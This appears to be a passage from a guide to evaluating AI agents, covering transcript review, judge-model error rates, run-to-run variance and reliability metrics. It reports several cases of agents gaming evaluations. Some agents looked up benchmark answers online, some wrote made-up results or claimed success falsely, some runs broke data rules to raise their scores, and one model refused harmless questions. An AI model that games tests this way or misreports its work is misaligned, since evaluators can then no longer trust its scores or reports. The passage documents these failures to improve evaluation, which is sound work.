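Readers need the column for successful trials to interpret the flags. Nearly all trials on SciCode and CORE-Bench had tool errors, but these were about as common in successes as in failures, so an engineer can learn very little from an agent's first error message. Recovery was more informative. On CORE-Bench, agents that at first failed to find their way around the files but then found what they needed succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 10% for the rest. On all three benchmarks, trials with a successful correction were roughly 1.5 to 3 times as likely to succeed as trials without one.

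Agents that checked their work also did better, by 13% to 87% in relative terms. This doesn't prove that checking helped, since an agent already close to a solution has more to check. Kapoor and colleagues note that to establish a cause, researchers would have to return to the point of failure, correct the error and rerun the rest of the trial.

Agents violated instructions in over 60% of failed trials on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, but the violations differed. A typical one on AssistantBench was stating that a bar had wheelchair access without checking any source. On CORE-Bench, the violation was writing the results file with the wrong field names or data types. The AssistantBench agent was guessing, while the CORE-Bench agent may have done all the scientific work and failed because of a formatting error. Agents also violated instructions in 45% of AssistantBench's successful trials,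 so a pass doesn't show that the agent followed them.

Barriers in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package, appeared in about 40% or more of failed trials. Some of these should be classified as infrastructure errors. The contrast between failed and successful trials on AssistantBench is misleading because Docent flagged a barrier there only when the agent never submitted a final answer, and such a trial can hardly succeed. On SciCode, barriers also appeared in 28% of successful trials, so a barrier doesn't always explain a failure.

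Docent also found shortcuts. In eight AssistantBench cases, the agent came across the benchmark's answers online. In at least two, it carried on without using the answer, which is a reason to record "found the answer" and "used the answer" separately. On CORE-Bench, a DeepSeek model ran into errors with a script and then wrote made-up values into the file. An o4-mini agent guessed its results from general knowledge without running the code.

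In one transcript from τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent bought a ticket with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the payment. In another, the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method when the customer's budget was $1,000.

The scaffold in those trials, the official one from the benchmark's repository, gave the model a few worked examples before each task. Docent's analysis revealed that some of the examples were actual test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had already finished the runs, and they discarded every score from that scaffold. The leak would tend to raise scores, but the scores themselves had shown no sign of it. The agents did make the wrong bookings, but trials with leaked examples are a poor guide to how often agents would make such mistakes in normal use.

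### Passing by looking up the answer

Luo and Peng had to plant answers for their agents to find. Benchmarks built from public software projects already have answers, because somebody has fixed each bug and published the fix.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, investigated how often agents take advantage of this. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports the company's 2026 audit of 731 trajectories by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on SWE-bench Pro. An auditing agent read the problem and the whole trajectory, without knowing whether the run had passed, and judged whether the model had worked out the fix or retrieved it. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved a known fix, usually from the public web but also from the project's stored history.

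Sometimes the environment revealed that a solution already existed. In a task from a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug, but the copy of the program on the test machine was newer than the fix. When the bug didn't appear, the agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Cursor then removed the project history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again:

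| Model | Standard harness | History and web closed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not stated | not stated | under 1 point |

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model and competes with Claude, and Jain recommends Cursor's private benchmark over public ones. Both are reasons for caution, but Composer's score fell the most, so the audit doesn't look like an advertisement. The older Opus 4.6 is a useful control because closing the web also removes documentation and other legitimate help. Losing that help seems to have barely affected its score, so most of the newer model's drop probably came from losing the fixes.

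If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes involved retrieval, it looked up the fix in about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't do so, which suggests that it could have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks on its own. A harness that rejected every pass with a retrieved fix would have badly underestimated the model. Reading the transcripts revealed the problem, but measuring its effect took a second run under stricter conditions. The exact figures also depend on the prompt, since the model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

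Whether a lookup is cheating depends on what the test is for. A programmer who finds an existing fix for a customer's bug has done a good job. But if people will read the score as a measure of ability to solve new problems, the report should state how many passes involved a known answer.

### How severe was it?

Once a harness has a list of violations, it needs some way to separate the trivial ones from the dangerous ones. Rabanser and colleagues give each violation a severity of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). If a trial contains several violations, only the worst one counts. Their safety score is

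safety = 1 − (share of trials with a violation × mean severity of violations)

Suppose two refund agents each pass 84 of 100 tasks and break a rule in four trials. The first sends its confirmation message slightly too early, which the shop rates as low severity (weight 0.25). The second pays people without checking who they are, which the shop rates as high severity (weight 1). Their pass rates and violation rates are identical, but the first agent's safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99 and the second's is 1 − 0.04 × 1 = 0.96.

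That gap looks small for such a large difference in risk. An agent that sent 16 early messages and never paid a stranger would also get 0.96, because the formula treats four minor slips as equal to one severe violation. No shop would accept that if the severe violation could empty a customer's account. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the report should give the number of violations at each level next to the score. It should also mark violations that cannot be undone, since a wrong seat assignment is much easier to correct than a payment to a thief.

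Rabanser and colleagues found markedly fewer violations among recent leading models on τ-bench, and few severe ones. But their basic protocol runs 26 tasks five times each, or 130 trials, which can easily miss rare events. If an agent committed a severe violation in 1% of trials, and the trials were independent, there would be a 27% chance of seeing none. A harness is more likely to catch severe violations if it adds tasks that tempt the agent to break the most important rules.

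In the invented example, the shop's team now runs its path rules over all of B's stored transcripts, including the 84 passes. The policy requires the agent to check whether the shop has already refunded an order, but none of the nine assertions covered this. B skipped the check in ten of its passes. None of those ten test orders had an earlier refund, so the final database was correct each time.

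The team rates a skipped check as medium and a payment before the identity check as high. B's safety score over its 98 completed trials is 0.96 if only the four early payments are counted, and 0.91 if the ten skipped checks are included. B's pass rate is unchanged, but the team now knows that B will sometimes pay a customer twice if the customer asks twice. The team adds an assertion for the missing check, along with several tasks in which the shop has already paid the refund, and runs both versions on those tasks.

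## How far can an automated reader of transcripts be trusted?

Ordinary code was enough to find the ten passes in which version B never checked for an earlier refund. It can't easily find conversations in which B misled a customer about when the money would arrive, because such statements can be phrased in too many ways. A person would notice them, but reading thousands of transcripts would take too long, so harnesses use another language model, called a judge, to read them. Judges also make mistakes, and their counts mean little until people have measured their error rates.

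### Setting up a judge

The work starts with a rubric, a written description of what the judge should look for. Kapoor and colleagues, who used GPT-5 as their judge, began with a simple question for each behaviour and revised it, usually until it was a full decision tree in plain language. Their rubric for AssistantBench asked whether the agent had failed at the same navigation action at least twice in a row without changing its approach. Two people applying that rule would usually get the same answer, whereas a question like "Did the agent use its tools badly?" would be too vague.

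The judge should read the transcript without seeing the grader's verdict. A judge that sees a failing verdict may label an ambiguous step a mistake, and a later comparison of failed and successful trials would then partly measure this bias. Cursor's audit of retrieved fixes withheld the verdict from its judge.

The judge must also cite the passage that supports each flag. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 agent transcripts in which people marked 841 errors. For each error, they recorded the step where it occurred, a quotation, a description and a level of impact. The same format suits a judge because ordinary code can confirm that the quoted words are in the transcript, and a person can check the flag without reading the rest of it.

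Finally, people check the judge by labelling a sample of transcripts by hand without seeing its answers. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, three experts each labelled 100 trajectories this way. They had the same information as the judge, so any disagreement came from judgement rather than missing facts. The sample has to include transcripts that the judge didn't flag, because otherwise people can't find the problems it missed.

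### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how a judge goes wrong:

- Precision is the share of flags that are right.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of clean transcripts that the judge leaves alone.

Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It reads 3,000 stored transcripts, of which 200 contain a misleading statement (all invented numbers):

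| | Misleading | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 140 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 2,660 | 2,700 |
| Total | 200 | 2,800 | 3,000 |

The judge classifies 94% of the transcripts correctly, but only 160 of its 300 flags are correct, a precision of 53%. Clean transcripts outnumber misleading ones by fourteen to one, so a small error rate on the clean ones produces nearly as many false flags as true ones. If half of the transcripts were misleading, the same judge would have a precision of 94%. Precision measured on one set of transcripts therefore doesn't apply to a set where the behaviour is rarer.

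Raw agreement with people has a similar weakness. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with a careful reader on 93% of these transcripts. Many studies therefore add Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that never flags anything.

### Judges against people

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known early test of automated judges. Six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories of web agents for success, side effects and repetition, and the study compared 12 judges with those labels. No judge had a precision above 70% for success, so at least 30% of the trajectories that each one marked as successful had failed. For side effects, which were rare, a judge built on GPT-4o mini had a precision of only about 7%.

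Those judge models are now obsolete, but it is still worth testing whether a judge accepts an agent's false claim of success. In one trajectory, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the trajectory. A rubric can guard against this by requiring evidence from a tool result or the screen, not from the agent's own account.

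In a larger comparison, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine graduate students label 931 trajectories of agents operating phones, with two to four people labeling each one. Accuracy ranged from about 76% to 91% across six judging methods, each run with five models. A simple prompt with a sample of screenshots did at least as well as more elaborate methods. The choice of judge could move an agent by up to 13 places in a ranking.

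Some judges were too strict and others too lenient. Among trajectories that at least four of five methods got wrong, 30 of the 48 errors with GPT-5-mini as the model were successes that the judges had rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 were failures that they had accepted. Accuracy alone can hide this difference. In one part of the data, GPT-5.2 and Qwen were both 88.8% accurate, but Qwen recognized 94% of the successes, compared with 76% for GPT-5.2, and also accepted more failures. Judges did not systematically favour agents built on their own model family, and Qwen was harsher on its own family's failures.

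Newer judges can do better when the question is narrow. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that adapt to a user's preferences, the judge checked individual criteria. Its task verdicts agreed with human labels on 97% of 100 trajectories (κ = 0.94), although only one person labelled each. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested judges on coding agents, using 200 instances with three annotators for each. The judges agreed well with people about file reading, environment integrity and resource exhaustion. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log.

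An automated judge's total can be nearly right even when some of its labels are wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT 5.6-Terra judged whether computer-using agents had noticed an earlier error in 245 runs. It counted 54 runs in which the agent had noticed, and people counted 53. But the judge and the people agreed on 92.2% of runs, so the judge must have made ten false flags and missed nine real cases. Its sensitivity was therefore 83% and its specificity 95%, close to the rates for the invented judge in the shop example.

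People disagree with each other too. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of the phone trajectories, and a second expert agreed with the first on 89.3% of the web trajectories that two people labelled. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled agents' reasoning with 17 kinds of error. Its judge agreed with two human raters 88.0% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 86.8% of the time. A judge with around 90% agreement may therefore be about as good as another person, but that still leaves many errors when the behaviour is rare.

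### Finding where it went wrong

Locating an error is much harder than deciding whether there was one. On *TRAIL*, the best of eight models tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% for identifying both the step and the type of error in transcripts of research tasks, and 5% in transcripts of coding tasks. The coding transcripts averaged more than 600,000 tokens, which was too long for three of the models to process.

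Models have improved since, but not enough to replace a human investigator. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the critical step in failed trajectories, and gave credit for answers up to three steps early. They averaged 40–44% across seven sets of transcripts. On coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro, none exceeded 26%. A report can include a model's suggested step to show an engineer where to start reading, but shouldn't count it as a finding.

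### What a check of flags can't find

The hand checks of Docent's flags by Kapoor and colleagues covered three rubrics:

| Flag | Flags checked | Right |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench: violated an instruction | 49 | 87% |
| τ-bench: violated an instruction | 36 | 94% |
| CORE-Bench: verified its work | 31 | 100% |

The samples are small, so even where all 31 flags were correct, the true precision could be as low as about 90%. The team didn't measure sensitivity, because missed cases are much harder to find in long transcripts. The behaviours could therefore be more common than the number of flags indicates.

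A judge can also detect a problem that its rubric has no category for. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, people found 23 distinct defects, but the automated gate, which decides whether a conversation passes, flagged none. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which described problems with the cart or with confirming the order. The rubric had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalization), and the judge filed 113 of those 114 notes under "brand voice". The gate ignored the categories and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed assertion. A better judge model wouldn't have helped, but adding a category for these problems and having the gate use it might have.

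Human readers miss defects as well. When two people independently labelled 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found 15 with defects and the other found 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. If a single reader supplies the labels, some of the judge's correct flags will look false, and defects that both missed won't count against the judge.

### Correcting an observed rate

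If a team knows its judge's error rates, it can estimate the true rate from the observed one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Flags come from real cases that the judge catches and clean transcripts that it wrongly flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

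Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The shop's judge flagged 10% of the transcripts, so the estimated share of misleading transcripts is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%, which is the 200 out of 3,000.

The estimate's reliability depends on the human labels behind it. A random sample of 150 transcripts would contain about ten misleading ones. If the judge flagged eight of those and wrongly flagged seven of the 140 clean ones, the error rates would be the same as before, but Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 13% for the true rate. With 600 labels and the same error rates, the interval narrows to about 4% to 10%. Specificity affects the estimate most. If it were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the estimated true rate would be zero.

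Labelling 50 flagged and 50 unflagged transcripts saves effort, but the calculation then has to weight the two groups by their true sizes. In the shop's case, readers would find about 27 misleading transcripts in the first group and probably one or none in the second. Without weighting, they would conclude that the judge catches over 95% of cases, when the real figure is 80%. The unweighted estimate is too high because each unflagged transcript in the sample represents many more transcripts than each flagged one.

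The formula can also give a negative estimate when the observed rate is very low. With a specificity of 0.95, the judge would flag 5% of transcripts even if all of them were clean, so any observed rate below 5% gives an estimate below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, set the estimate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. Such a zero means that the judge can't distinguish the true rate from zero. The coffee agent's gate flagged nothing, so no correction could have recovered the 23 defects.

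The most serious failure comes from comparing two systems with one set of judge error rates. Suppose A and B both mislead customers in 6.7% of conversations, but B's writing style lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.90. The judge will flag 10% of A's transcripts and 14.7% of B's. If the shop corrects both figures using the judge's error rates on A, its estimate for B will be 12.9%, almost twice its estimate for A, even though their true rates are the same.

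*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example of a judge reversing the ranking of two small models that answered biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero when a judge is barely better than chance, as this one was on Gemma's answers. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error.

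Separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but the formula then gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them, got the direction right but produced estimates of 14 to 15 points, which were too high. When a judge is this poor, more human labels or a better judge will help more than another formula.

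### What to publish with a judged figure

Fiedler recommends stating whether a figure is raw or corrected, how the team obtained the error rates, and how uncertain they are. For the shop, the full record could look like this (again with invented numbers):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model name, exact version and settings, the same for A and B |
| Rubric | Full text and version number |
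| Input | Whole transcript, without the grader's verdict |
| Human sample for B | 600 random transcripts, two readers each, without the judge's answers |
| Agreement between readers | 95% before discussion |
| Agreement of judge and readers | 94%, κ = 0.61 |
| Sensitivity | 32 of 40 (0.80) |
| Specificity | 532 of 560 (0.95) |
| Observed rate | 300 of 3,000 (10%) |
| Corrected rate | 6.7%, 95% interval 4–10% |

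Before comparing two versions of an agent, a team needs a separate human-labeled sample and the judge's error rates for each. The judge's exact version also matters, because a provider's update could change the results even if the agent hasn't changed. A team that can't afford human labels can still use the judge's flags to choose which transcripts people read, but it shouldn't publish them as a rate.

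## How much does the result change when the same test is run again?

Version B passed 84 of 100 tasks, but it tried each one only once. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same version would probably get a different score if it ran the same tasks again. This randomness alone could explain B's four-point lead over A.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured how much scores vary between repeated runs, using three open models in two scaffolds at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance goes into the choice of each token. Each of the twelve combinations ran ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, even though the setup stayed the same. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. An improvement of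 two or three points between single runs, which many papers report, may therefore be luck. The best of these agents passed about 64% of the tasks, and an agent that passes nearly all of them has less room to vary.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

The same prompt often produces different text when it is run again, even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Willison (2025) quotes the article's conclusion that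 varying server load, and therefore varying batch size, is the main reason almost all hosted models give inconsistent results. The rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks and therefore what it writes afterwards.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread between runs. At that setting, Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% in one scaffold, and its standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points in the other. Temperature 0 can also make an agent much worse. DeepSWE-preview's mean score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a team that tested it at temperature 0 and deployed it at its normal setting would have underestimated it. Many reasoning models can't be tested this way because their providers don't let users set the temperature.

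Two runs of the same task usually diverge very early. With DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first difference was the 5th token at the normal temperature and the 56th at temperature 0, both within the first few percent of the trajectory. A different word often doesn't change the result, since an agent can express the same plan in many ways, but sometimes the plans differ too. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked inside a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and passed.

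An agent's environment also adds variation between runs. Tools can take longer to respond, and a simulated shop customer may phrase the same complaint differently.

### One task, 52 times

A benchmark score averages over many tasks, so good luck on one partly cancels bad luck on another. A team that gives an agent a single job doesn't get the benefit of this averaging. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this case in *Identical Runs, Different Results* by repeating one task. The agent receives a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and tries to improve it. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. They tested three agents with two models each, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

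Among the runs that followed the task's rules, the six pairings of agent and model had average scores within 0.0095 of each other. Repeated runs of the same pairing had a median standard deviation of 0.0107, so luck mattered more than the choice of agent and model. When two pairings that used the same model were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. The number of runs needed for a fair comparison depends on the size of the difference. Retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, so nearly all of the variation came from what the agents did.

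A single run was still enough to show that these agents could improve the starting program, but not which agent did it best. The starting program scored 0.7148, and every run that followed the rules beat it, though one beat it by only 0.0007.

### Passing at least once and passing every time

Once a harness has several trials of each task, it can report two more figures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials passes. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k of them pass. If c of a task's n trials passed, the usual estimators are

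pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The harness calculates these for each task and then averages over the tasks. When k is 1, both equal the pass rate.

Suppose four of five trials passed and k is 3. There are ten ways to pick three trials from five. Since only one trial failed, every pick contains a pass, and pass@3 is 1.0. Only four of the ten picks leave out the failed trial, so pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing the pass rate, which here gives 0.8³ = 0.51, overestimates pass^3 on average. If the agent's true chance of passing the task is 0.8, its true pass^3 is 0.51. Over many sets of five trials, counting picks gives an average of 0.51, while cubing the pass rate gives an average of 0.58.

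These figures can separate agents that a pass rate can't. Take two invented agents, one steady and one unsteady, that both pass 80% of trials on a set of 100 tasks:

| Agent | Pass rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always passes the same 80 tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unsteady: has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | over 99.9% | 33% |

Readers can't calculate the figures in this table from the headline score alone. Both agents score 80%, and raising that to the fifth power gives each a 33% chance of passing all five runs, which is far too low for the steady agent.

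*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that DeepSWE-preview had a pass rate of 34.4% in one scaffold. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only 15.5% in all five (pass^5).

Which figure to emphasize depends on how the attempts are used. A programmer who can test five patches and keep one that works should look at pass@k. A shop whose refund agent gets one attempt per customer should look at pass^k, because five customers with the same problem should all get the right answer. Harnesses should report k with either figure, because pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k grows.

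Keeping the best of several attempts can also reward cheating. Ten of the 312 runs in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on labelled flights reserved for evaluation, and the seven highest scores came from those ten. Without the ten runs, the best score dropped from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Retries still helped when the rule-breaking runs were rejected first, with the best of three attempts typically scoring 0.0081 better than a single attempt, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst pairings.

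### Measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues built a fuller set of measures and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times.

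Their measure of outcome consistency depends on p, the share of a task's trials that passed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that passes half the time scores 0. The steady agent would score 1 and the unsteady one 0.36. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside a pass rate. It also somewhat overstates consistency when there are few trials. Over five trials, an agent that passes at random half the time would average 0.2 rather than 0, because some tasks will have uneven numbers of passes and failures by chance.

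Consistency of path has two measures. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two trials, and the second compares the order of the actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the shop's agent finds the order, verifies identity, reads the policy, refunds and confirms in one trial, then swaps the first two steps in the next. Each type of action occurs equally often in both trials, so the first measure is 1. Turning one five-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the second is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

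Resource consistency measures how much quantities such as cost, time and the number of calls vary. The harness divides each quantity's standard deviation by its mean, then averages these ratios. The score is e^(−v), where v is that average. If each standard deviation is half the mean, the agent scores 0.61.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same types of action across trials but in a different order, and their resource use varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a web summary of the study, suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

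That explanation is a reason not to make path consistency a goal for every agent. The shop's order constraint already covers the one sequence that matters to the shop. Rabanser and colleagues accept that teams may leave path consistency out of the overall score where variety is useful.

Inconsistent agents would be easier to manage if their stated confidence predicted when they were likely to fail. In the study, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better than earlier ones did, but on τ-bench, keeping only the cases with the highest confidence ratings usually worked no better than keeping cases at random. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, whose ratings were still only modestly useful. The shop shouldn't rely on its agent's confidence ratings to identify the cases that need a person.

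### Rephrased requests, faults and altered tools

Identical repeats are a lenient test, because real customers don't all type the same sentence. Rabanser and colleagues therefore changed the conditions in three ways and measured robustness as

robustness = accuracy under the changed conditions / accuracy under the original conditions

with a maximum of 1. First, GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, missing capitals and phrases like "latest census pls". Second, the harness altered the tools without changing what they did. A field called "reservation_id" became "reservationId", and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. Third, it simulated faults such as timeouts, server errors and refused connections in 20% of tool calls.

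Most models handled faults and altered tools well, but some lost a lot of accuracy when given rewritten requests. The loss was particularly large on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different search. The study calls this pattern counterintuitive, since a server error seems a bigger problem than a typo.

The fault test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. An error would reach the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of calls. An agent that made ten calls would have about a one in five chance of seeing any error, so high scores on this test are weak evidence that agents handle faults well.

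The ratio can also hide changes that cancel out. If rewording a request makes an agent fail ten tasks that it used to pass and pass ten that it used to fail, its robustness is still 1. A report should therefore list the tasks whose results changed.

For a refund agent, the most useful test of this kind would use a payment tool that makes the payment and then times out. An agent that handles the timeout badly will try again and pay the customer twice.

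Rabanser and colleagues conclude that over two years, agents' accuracy improved steadily but their reliability improved only slightly, with more improvement on τ-bench than on GAIA. The evidence for this trend is fairly narrow. They tested agents on just two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and chose the measures and weights themselves. They also used temperature 0 wherever they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

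### Does reliability add anything to capability?

Separate measures of reliability are redundant only for an agent that succeeds 100% of the time, because such an agent is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues make this point in reply to some people who argue that the measures are unnecessary because reliability will improve as models do. Below 100%, two agents can have the same score even though one is steady across runs and the other is not, and only the steady one is easy to debug.

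Newer models provide a test of the argument. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each consisting of an original question and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest score, which the paper calls family pass^4, requires the right answer on four tries at each of the four questions, or 16 right answers in all. These are the results for the five best models:

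| Requirement | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One try at one question | 95.6–97.8% | 96.9% |
| Four tries at one question, all right | 93.8–97.5% | 95.5% |
| Four tries at each of four questions, all right | 80.5–92.4% | 85.8% |

About ten points of the drop from 97% to 86% come from requiring right answers to four different questions. Repeating a question accounts for only a little over one point, so the drop is weak evidence that the models are erratic. Small error rates add up quickly when every answer must be right. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in business software, gives the example of an agent that has a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent checks and therefore passes all 12 only 54% of the time.

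The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is close to the steady agent in the invented example. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries, so most of its errors were on a few questions that it always got wrong. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, was far less steady, dropping from 74.8% on one try to 60.9% on all four.

The results partly support the objection. Ranking the 18 models by the strict score gives almost the same order as ranking them by single tries, with only two neighbouring pairs changing places. The extra runs are therefore little help in finding the best of these models, but they are very useful for judging whether a model is good enough for a job. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% of single tries but got through only 63.0% of the families without a mistake. Its refusals to answer harmless questions account for 4.4 points of the shortfall.

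Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the 86% is not a success rate for everyday questions. It also isn't clearly worse than what people would manage. On the original questions, the only ones people tried, individuals were right 90.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get four such questions right in a row only 68% of the time. The test also has no tools or long sequences of actions, where an early difference between two runs has more time to grow.

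### Which error bar answers which question

A pass rate needs an error bar, and which one depends on what the pass rate is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two possibilities. A score can estimate benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the benchmark's own tasks, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all tasks of the same kind, of which the benchmark is a sample.

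With N tasks and m trials of each, the simplest standard errors are

for these tasks: √(W / (N × m))

for tasks of this kind: √(V / N)

W is the average variance between trials of the same task, and V is the variance between the tasks' observed pass rates. The 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard errors on each side.

The steady agent gets the same result on each task in every trial, so its score of 80% on these 100 tasks is exact. As an estimate for all tasks of this kind, the score has an error bar of about 8 points each way, however many times the test is repeated, because another set of 100 tasks might contain more or fewer that the agent can do. The unsteady agent is equally likely to pass any of the tasks, so all of its uncertainty comes from chance variation between trials. With five trials of each task, its error bar is about 3.5 points each way, both for these 100 tasks and for all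 tasks of this kind. After a single run of each agent, the usual calculation would give 8 points for both, and nobody could tell which agent was steady.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set tested reading small tables, and the other tested spotting invalid arguments. Results on each table question were more consistent from trial to trial, but the table questions differed more from one another. Running more trials would therefore help more with the argument questions, while adding more questions would help more with the tables.

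The choice of error bar can change a conclusion. According to NIST, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A team needs the error bar for benchmark accuracy if it wants to know whether it can reproduce a score, or whether a change broke something in a fixed set of tests. To make a claim about how an agent will handle future customers, it needs the error bar for generalized accuracy, which is usually wider. That error bar assumes that the tasks are like a random sample of what customers will ask, which is rarely true of tasks that a team wrote by hand. Keller and colleagues recommend a more elaborate statistical model that can narrow it but requires more assumptions about the data.

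### Version B, five times

In the invented example, the shop has now run version B five times on its original 100 tasks, counting the first run. It leaves the grader uncorrected so that the scores are comparable. B passes 68 tasks in all five runs, fails 7 in all five, and passes each of the other 25 in three.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass rate in each run | 84%, 79%, 86%, 81%, 85% |
| Average pass rate | 83% |
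| pass@5 | 93% |
| pass^5 | 68% |
| 95% error bar for these 100 tasks | ±2.4 points |
| 95% error bar for tasks of this kind | ±5.6 points |

Version B's second run scored 79%, one point below version A's only result. If the team had seen that run first, it might have dropped B.

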